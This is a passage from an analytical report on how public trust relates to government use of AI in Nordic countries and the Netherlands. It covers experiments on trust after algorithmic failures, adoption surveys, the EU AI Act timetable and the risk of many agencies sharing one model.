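*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Institutional Trust* (Prelle, 2025) proposes a more direct test in Italy. Participants first say how much they trust a welfare institution's decision without knowing how it was reached, then learn whether a person, an AI system or a combination of the two made it. Prelle expects the reaction to depend on people's earlier trust in institutions and their experience with them. The conference summary from July 2025 describes the design but gives no results. Even this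 experiment would test only how people react to learning that AI was involved, not how they react to learning that it was wrong.

To test whether people who trust an agency more also lose more trust when its algorithm fails, an experiment would need to measure participants' trust in that agency, show some of them a failure by its algorithm, and compare how far trust falls among those who started high and those who started low. None of the experiments described here does all of this. The experiment would also need a group that reads about no failure, because people who give an unusually high rating one day tend to give a slightly lower one the next by chance, and researchers could mistake this drop for a reaction to the failure.

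Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose answers on a seven-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points and each of four groups (high or low prior trust, with or without a failure) has 100 people. The margin of error for the difference between the fall in trust among high-trust people and the fall among low-trust people is 1.96 × 1.5 × √(4/100), or about 0.6 points. That is larger than the gain in trust that Wuttke and colleagues measured. Detecting a difference of 0.25 points would take at least 550 people per group, or about 2,200 in total.

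### From short texts to real scandals

Participants in these experiments read a short text and answer questions right away. They have not lost money or been accused of fraud. Real victims deal with an agency for months or years, and how it treats them after the mistake may matter more than the mistake itself. The experiments come closer to the experience of reading about a mistake in the news, but people who read about a real scandal see many stories, hear politicians argue about them and already know something about the agency.

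The texts also present errors as certain, while in real cases people dispute them. Longoni and colleagues told participants that a state review had found most calculations wrong, whereas the Swedish Social Insurance Agency and Udbetaling Danmark both rejected criticism of their models. The researchers chose unambiguous errors and say that reactions to less clear ones remain an open question. These experiments cannot show whether an agency's denial protects its reputation or damages it further.

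People's stated intentions are a weak guide to their behavior. A parent who needs money may apply for benefits even after saying that an algorithm would put her off. Administrative records could show whether applications fell after a scandal, but new agency rules or a change in the economy could also explain a fall.

An effect found in experiments can be real and still not show up in national ratings, because most participants read about the failure but most of the public misses the story. Suppose that reading about a failure lowers trust by half a point on a seven-point scale and that one adult in five notices the news. The national average then falls by 0.1 points. With the same spread of answers as before, the margin of error for a change between two surveys of 1,000 people is 0.13 points. The surveys would probably not detect the fall, which may partly explain why the Swedish ratings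 barely changed.

The Nordic countries are poorly represented. The strongest evidence on spillover is American, and the best on blame and staff is Dutch. The Norwegian experiments concern the ordinary use of AI. König and Arnesen (2025) asked 4,569 Norwegians about a teacher who uses AI to help assess students and an official who uses it to divide money among schools. Using AI made both seem less warm and less competent, and people who saw them that way found the decisions less acceptable. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with the people affected. Johannesson and Arnesen, in *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations*, found that AI support sometimes changes what kind of caseworker Norwegians want.

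Seeming cold could matter when an agency turns someone down. Hansen (2021), who designed an experiment with a representative sample of Danes, argues that officials can reduce the damage a rejection does to trust in government by being warm and friendly. If so, an agency that uses a computer to issue refusals gives up one way of keeping people's trust, even when every refusal is correct.

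## How trust affects the pace of AI adoption in government

Trust may also affect which AI systems agencies introduce, and how soon. Countries whose people trust the courts and police use more AI than most of Europe, but trust in the state probably explains little of the difference.

### Adoption in high-trust and low-trust countries

The table shows two measures of AI use in 2025 from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The figures for individuals give the share of people aged 16 to 74 who in the previous three months had used generative AI, which produces text or images on request. They come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The company figures cover firms with at least ten employees. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports them for EU countries, and Inzonex's *AI & industrial efficiency in Norway*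 reports them for Norway.

| | Companies using AI | People using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% | 48% |
| Finland | 37.8% | 46% |
| Norway | 28.9% | 56% |
| EU average | 20.0% | 33% |
| Bulgaria | 8.5% | 23% |
| Romania | 5.2% | 18% |

Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) reports that 35.0% of Swedish companies used AI, up from 25.2% a year earlier. Euronews (2026) reports that 26.6% of Dutch people used AI for work in 2025, compared with 27.2% of Danes, 15% of people across the EU and 1.3% of Hungarians. Norway ranked first of 33 countries, with 35.4%. Aleksandra Przegalińska, a professor at Kozminski University in Warsaw, told Euronews that Norway's lead fits its strong digital public sector, high public trust, good skills and mature employers. Because Norway has all four, its ranking cannot show which of them matters.

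Other figures suggest that trust in the state is not the main cause. AI use differs more between countries among companies than among individuals, and companies do not need citizens to trust the state before they buy software. Danish companies were eight times as likely to use AI as Romanian ones, while Danes were less than three times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI. Denmark also leads Finland on both measures, although 43% of Danes trust their civil service, compared with 69% of Finns. In Malta and Estonia, which lack the Nordic countries' reputation for social trust, 47% of people used generative AI, almost the same share as in Denmark.

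Few people avoid generative AI out of distrust. Among Europeans who had not used it, 64% said the main reason was that they did not need it, and only 7% named privacy or security. Use was higher among highly educated people (49%) than among those with little formal education (22%).

These figures count any use, however small. Statistics Sweden found that a significant share of the companies using AI had no clearly defined purpose for it.

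### What public bodies use AI for

Ramboll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026), an annual survey that the consultancy runs with public partners, found that 66% of Norwegian public bodies used AI in 2026, up from 54% in 2025 and 20% in 2024. Respondents included 63 state bodies and 182 municipalities and counties, so the figures mostly reflect local government. Most use was limited. Of all respondents, 62% said they used AI "to some extent", which leaves only about 4% who used it more. A separate survey, reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*, found that 70% of state bodies used AI in 2025, up from 34% in autumn 2023.

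The next table gives Ramboll's figures for particular tasks.

| Task | In daily use | Planned within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing documents and drafting text | 59% | 20% |
| Information assistants, such as chatbots | 43% | 17% |
| Help with casework and understanding rules | 28% | 32% |
| Drafting case documents, for example after a conversation | 28% | 26% |
| AI built into specialist systems, for example to support decisions | 17% | 34% |
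| Analysing complex data | 11% | 26% |
| Prediction, for example of school absence | 5% | 12% |
| Helping residents apply for support | 3% | 12% |

Most of this is the kind of writing help that staff in Tromsø used for their school report. Some of the chatbots, such as NAV's Frida, are older programs that choose from answers staff have written. The survey has no category for agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a case by themselves. The closest category is AI built into specialist systems, which half of public bodies will use by 2027 if they keep to their plans.

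*Rapport Klarspråk 2026* (2026), a survey by Norway's language council, Språkrådet, found that more than half of public bodies use AI to make their texts clearer. The writer or a colleague usually checks the result by hand. Tromsø relied on the same kind of check, which failed when managers brought the deadline forward.

Of the Norwegian public bodies, 83% reported that AI had helped them finish tasks faster, up from 61% in 2025. Fewer reported better quality (63%), lower costs (37%) or reduced staffing (10%). These are managers' impressions. Ramboll had earlier found that only one in ten state bodies had set specific goals for generative AI. Without a goal or a starting measurement, nobody can check how much time the tools save. Ramboll thinks staff do work faster but spend the time they save on their other work.

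Norway aims to have every state body using AI by 2030, digitalisation minister Karianne Tung said in Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*. An agency could meet that target by letting a few employees draft emails with it. Danish politicians instead aim to free up staff time, but *AI i den offentlige sektor* (2026), by Implement Consulting Group, argues that many organisations are still far from achieving this. The firm advises on such projects, so it has an interest in saying so. In Sweden, municipalities, regions and agencies have worked with AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, on a shared assistant called Svea.

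### Trust in the state without trust in its AI

Norwegians grew more wary of AI as the country's agencies adopted it. In Ramboll's survey of about 1,000 people, the share who accepted authorities using their data to develop AI services fell from 41% in 2025 to 31% in 2026, with a margin of error of about 4 points for the change. In 2026, 39% objected to AI supporting decisions about them, and among those aged 16 to 24, half did. Ramboll notes that Norwegians still trust their institutions, but concludes that this trust does not automatically carry over to AI.

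Swedes' acceptance of automated decisions depends on the type of decision. In a late 2024 survey of 1,801 people, reported by Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk in *Can Automation Increase Quality of Government?*, 77% considered it appropriate for computers to decide tax returns, but only 29% said the same of income support, the last-resort benefit that municipalities pay, and 25% of citizenship. Most expected computers to be more impartial than civil servants, but 77% expected them to take less account of people's situations, and 72% expected the decisions to be less transparent.

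Swedes may accept the Tax Agency's use of computers because they trust the agency, which is among the best-rated in the country. Sundberg and colleagues mention this explanation, but note that tax returns are also standardised and familiar to nearly everyone. Deciding on income support requires judging somebody's circumstances, so people could prefer a human there even if they trusted the municipality completely. Asking people about a simple and a difficult decision by the same agency would separate the two explanations.

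Danes make similar distinctions. Sandberg, de Vreese and van Dalen (2026), in *Opbakning til AI i det offentlige afspejler forskelle i danskernes erfaringer*, found that 86% would use a simple chatbot when applying for a building permit, but only 58% would use one to identify symptoms of a skin disease. Support fell as the AI became more advanced and autonomous, and Danes were especially opposed to AI making ethical choices or deciding cases. People who often use generative AI were more willing, but the survey cannot show whether using it makes people more positive or positive people use it more. Unlike in Norway, young people were about as willing as older ones.

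These surveys suggest that people will accept most of what Norwegian agencies use AI for today, but will be less comfortable with what the agencies plan next. When AI helps an official draft a letter, the official still makes the decision. An AI agent that collects the evidence and prepares the outcome is closer to what Danes reject, even if an official signs at the end.

### The claim that trust speeds up adoption

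*Redegørelse om Danmarks Digitale Udvikling* (2026), the Danish digital ministry's yearly report, says that a population with great trust in its digital solutions helps Denmark seize new technological opportunities. Trusting people will probably object less to new systems and be more willing to let authorities share data about them.

In Norway, year-to-year changes in trust did not set the pace of AI adoption in government. Trust in the public administration fell from 62% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, according to the DFØ citizen survey, while the share of public bodies using AI rose from 14% to 54%. The next year, that share rose by another 12 points, while public acceptance of data use fell by 10 points. Adoption may still require some minimum level of trust, and trust in Norway may never have fallen below it.

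Managers named other large barriers to safe use of AI. In 2026, 42% named a lack of skills and 37% named uncertainty about risks such as discrimination and security. Almost half the municipalities said the investment cost too much. Only one in seven public bodies felt well supported by the national authorities. The government has since set up KI Norge, a centre that will give guidance and help run a regulatory sandbox like the one used to examine NAV's sick-leave model.

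The argument about data sharing is stronger for the older systems than for language models. Public acceptance of registers probably helped Danish authorities build the linked records that risk scoring and automatic payments depend on. Shortening a report with a language model doesn't require a population register, so an agency's long experience with registers gives it little advantage. Where data sharing required new permission, as in Gladsaxe and at NAV, the law stopped the project despite high trust.

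### The claim that trust weakens scrutiny

People who assume that an agency is competent may not look closely at its systems, so faults could last longer. In *Algorithmic Rule*, a book published by a progressive foundation and a Swedish trade union, Vinge and Fjaestad (2025) argue that algorithms put public decisions beyond scrutiny even in Sweden, which has guaranteed access to official documents since 1766. They also doubt that a human decision-maker solves the problem, because an employee may find it hard to reject a computer's proposal.

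A program that Gothenburg used to assign children to schools measured distances in a straight line, even across the river that divides the city. According to Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025), the system misplaced thousands of pupils. The city would not release the code, and it opposed a legal challenge by arguing that the plaintiffs had not proved they needed the code, which they could not do without seeing it.

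The survey by Sundberg and colleagues found that 77% of people in Sweden did not know that computers make some public decisions. Many of those who accept automated tax decisions must therefore be unaware that they already receive them. This suggests that the public itself does little to scrutinize these systems, since people cannot watch for faults in a system they have never heard of.

The Swedish benefits model and Finland's automated decisions without a legal basis both lasted for years, which gives some support to the argument that high trust lets faults persist. But both had critics inside the state, so the problem was more that the agencies could ignore criticism than that nobody checked. Faults can evidently also last for years without high trust. The British Post Office prosecuted branch managers from 1999 to 2015 over losses that often came from errors in its accounting software,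 and Britain is not known for unusually high trust in its institutions. Testing the argument would require comparing how long similar faults lasted in high-trust and low-trust countries, including faults that officials found and corrected before any scandal.

Norwegian public bodies appear to be adopting AI faster than they are developing controls for it. The share using AI more than tripled between 2024 and 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share that had made digitalisation part of their overall strategy, or systematically followed a separate digital strategy, fell from 54% to 50%. Weak scrutiny could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of skilled staff.

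### The claim that scandals slow useful tools

The Dutch benefits scandal was the worst of the scandals in the five countries, so the Netherlands should show the clearest delay if caution spreads from one failure to AI in general. In 2025, however, the Dutch used AI at work about as much as Danes and slightly more than Finns. The comparison covers all employers, so a delay in government may not show up in it. In December 2023 the Dutch government told its ministries and agencies that they should in principle not use generative AI without a contract with the supplier, which ruled out the free version of ChatGPT. It allowed wider use under conditions in April 2025. The official reasons for the restriction were data protection and copyright, so it is weak evidence that the scandal slowed adoption.

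The invented sources in Tromsø came to light in March 2025, but more Norwegian public bodies were using AI by the following spring. Growth slowed from 34 percentage points in one year to 12, which is normal once the easiest adopters have started. The share of bodies that saw uncertainty about risk as a large barrier rose from 25% to 37%. Ramboll thinks this is because more of them have reached the stage where legal and ethical problems arise. The Tromsø case may have contributed, and the wording of the question also changed between the two years.

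Caution may have slowed the adoption of predictive tools more than that of other AI tools. In Norway, 5% of public bodies use AI for prediction every day, compared with 59% for working on documents. Amsterdam, Gladsaxe and NAV dropped models that predicted something about individuals, while no public body seems to have given up writing assistants after the scandal in Tromsø. This fits the idea that scandals make agencies avoid systems similar to the ones that failed. But prediction also requires good data and specialists, which many municipalities lack, so it would probably be rare even without the scandals.

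A scandal could move AI into other parts of government without reducing its overall use. An agency that avoids risk scores may still give caseworkers a language model that summarises each file, but a poor summary can also lead them to suspect an honest person.

### The timetable of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits and essential services, or to reduce or reclaim them. Duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed these duties by 16 months.

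| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark content for generative systems already on the market in August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, education and employment |
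| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

The transparency duties are therefore the main change for public bodies in 2026, according to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They matter most for citizen chat services. The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules people have written, so it would not have applied to Denmark's debt collection system, EFI. A general writing assistant is not normally high-risk, so most current use by Norwegian agencies falls outside the strictest rules. Norway is not in the EU and needs its own law to apply the Act.

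The amendment gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards that tell suppliers how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that supervise them. Agencies that hesitate because they are unsure of the risks may have benefited little from a deadline without finished standards. But the new dates also give agencies a reason to rush. An agency that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless it changes the design significantly, while one that waits until January 2028 must comply at once. An unfair model could affect many people in the more than two and a half years between those deadlines.

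The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amendment only requires them to take measures to support that understanding, although lack of skills is the barrier Norwegian agencies mention most. It also allows organisations that use high-risk AI, as well as those that supply it, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. This could help agencies like those in Sweden that were unsure which data they could use to check for discrimination.

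National rules also affect the pace of adoption, so an agency that stays within the law can move faster in one country than in another. Finland excludes machine learning from automated administrative decisions, and the Dutch tax administration has until the end of 2026 to test its riskiest selection tools.

### One model in many agencies

The older systems mostly failed one agency at a time. A fault in the Dutch risk model affected people who applied for childcare benefit, but no other country's authorities used that model. A tax office, a hospital and a hundred municipalities can all use the same language model from one of a few large companies. If an update makes it worse at summarising files in Norwegian, all of them get worse summaries at once.

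Suppose 100 agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If they use unrelated systems, an average of one fails per year, and at least one fails in 63% of years. If they all use the same model and every failure comes from the model, all 100 fail together in an average of one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures is the same, but a single failure may go unnoticed outside one town, while 100 at once would be a national scandal.

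Distrust could spread further when agencies share a model. In American experiments by Longoni and colleagues, distrust spread less when people learned that different contractors had built the algorithms. Agencies that buy from the same supplier cannot offer that reassurance, and the public would be right to expect related faults. Having a model check its own work also protects less than it seems to, because the model may repeat its mistake.

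Danmarks Statistik, the national statistics office, found in 2025 that nine in ten Danish users of generative AI used ChatGPT and 30% used Microsoft's Copilot. These figures cover individuals, whereas agencies buy through contracts, but Digitaliseringsministeriet, the digital affairs ministry, warns of a similar dependence. It says that a few global companies control central platforms, which leaves Denmark with less control over its data and technology, and that there is no agreed way to measure how dependent a country is. The Danish government has set aside money to reduce this dependence.

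Governments already use shared systems. Job centres across Denmark sent out the same unclear standard letter, which Copenhagen's complaints body criticised, and the fault reached people wherever the system was in use. But the supplier of a shared system can also correct a fault everywhere at once, and agencies can split the cost of testing that small municipalities could not do alone. How much agencies gain depends on whether anyone reports the fault. An agency that kept quiet about one, as the Swedish Employment Service did, would leave every other user of the system exposed.

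Agencies that use the same model can still reduce the risk of failing together. They give it different instructions and documents, so some faults will affect only one agency, and they can keep using an older version until they have tested the new one. They can also keep staff able to do the work without it, although this uses some of the time the model was supposed to save.
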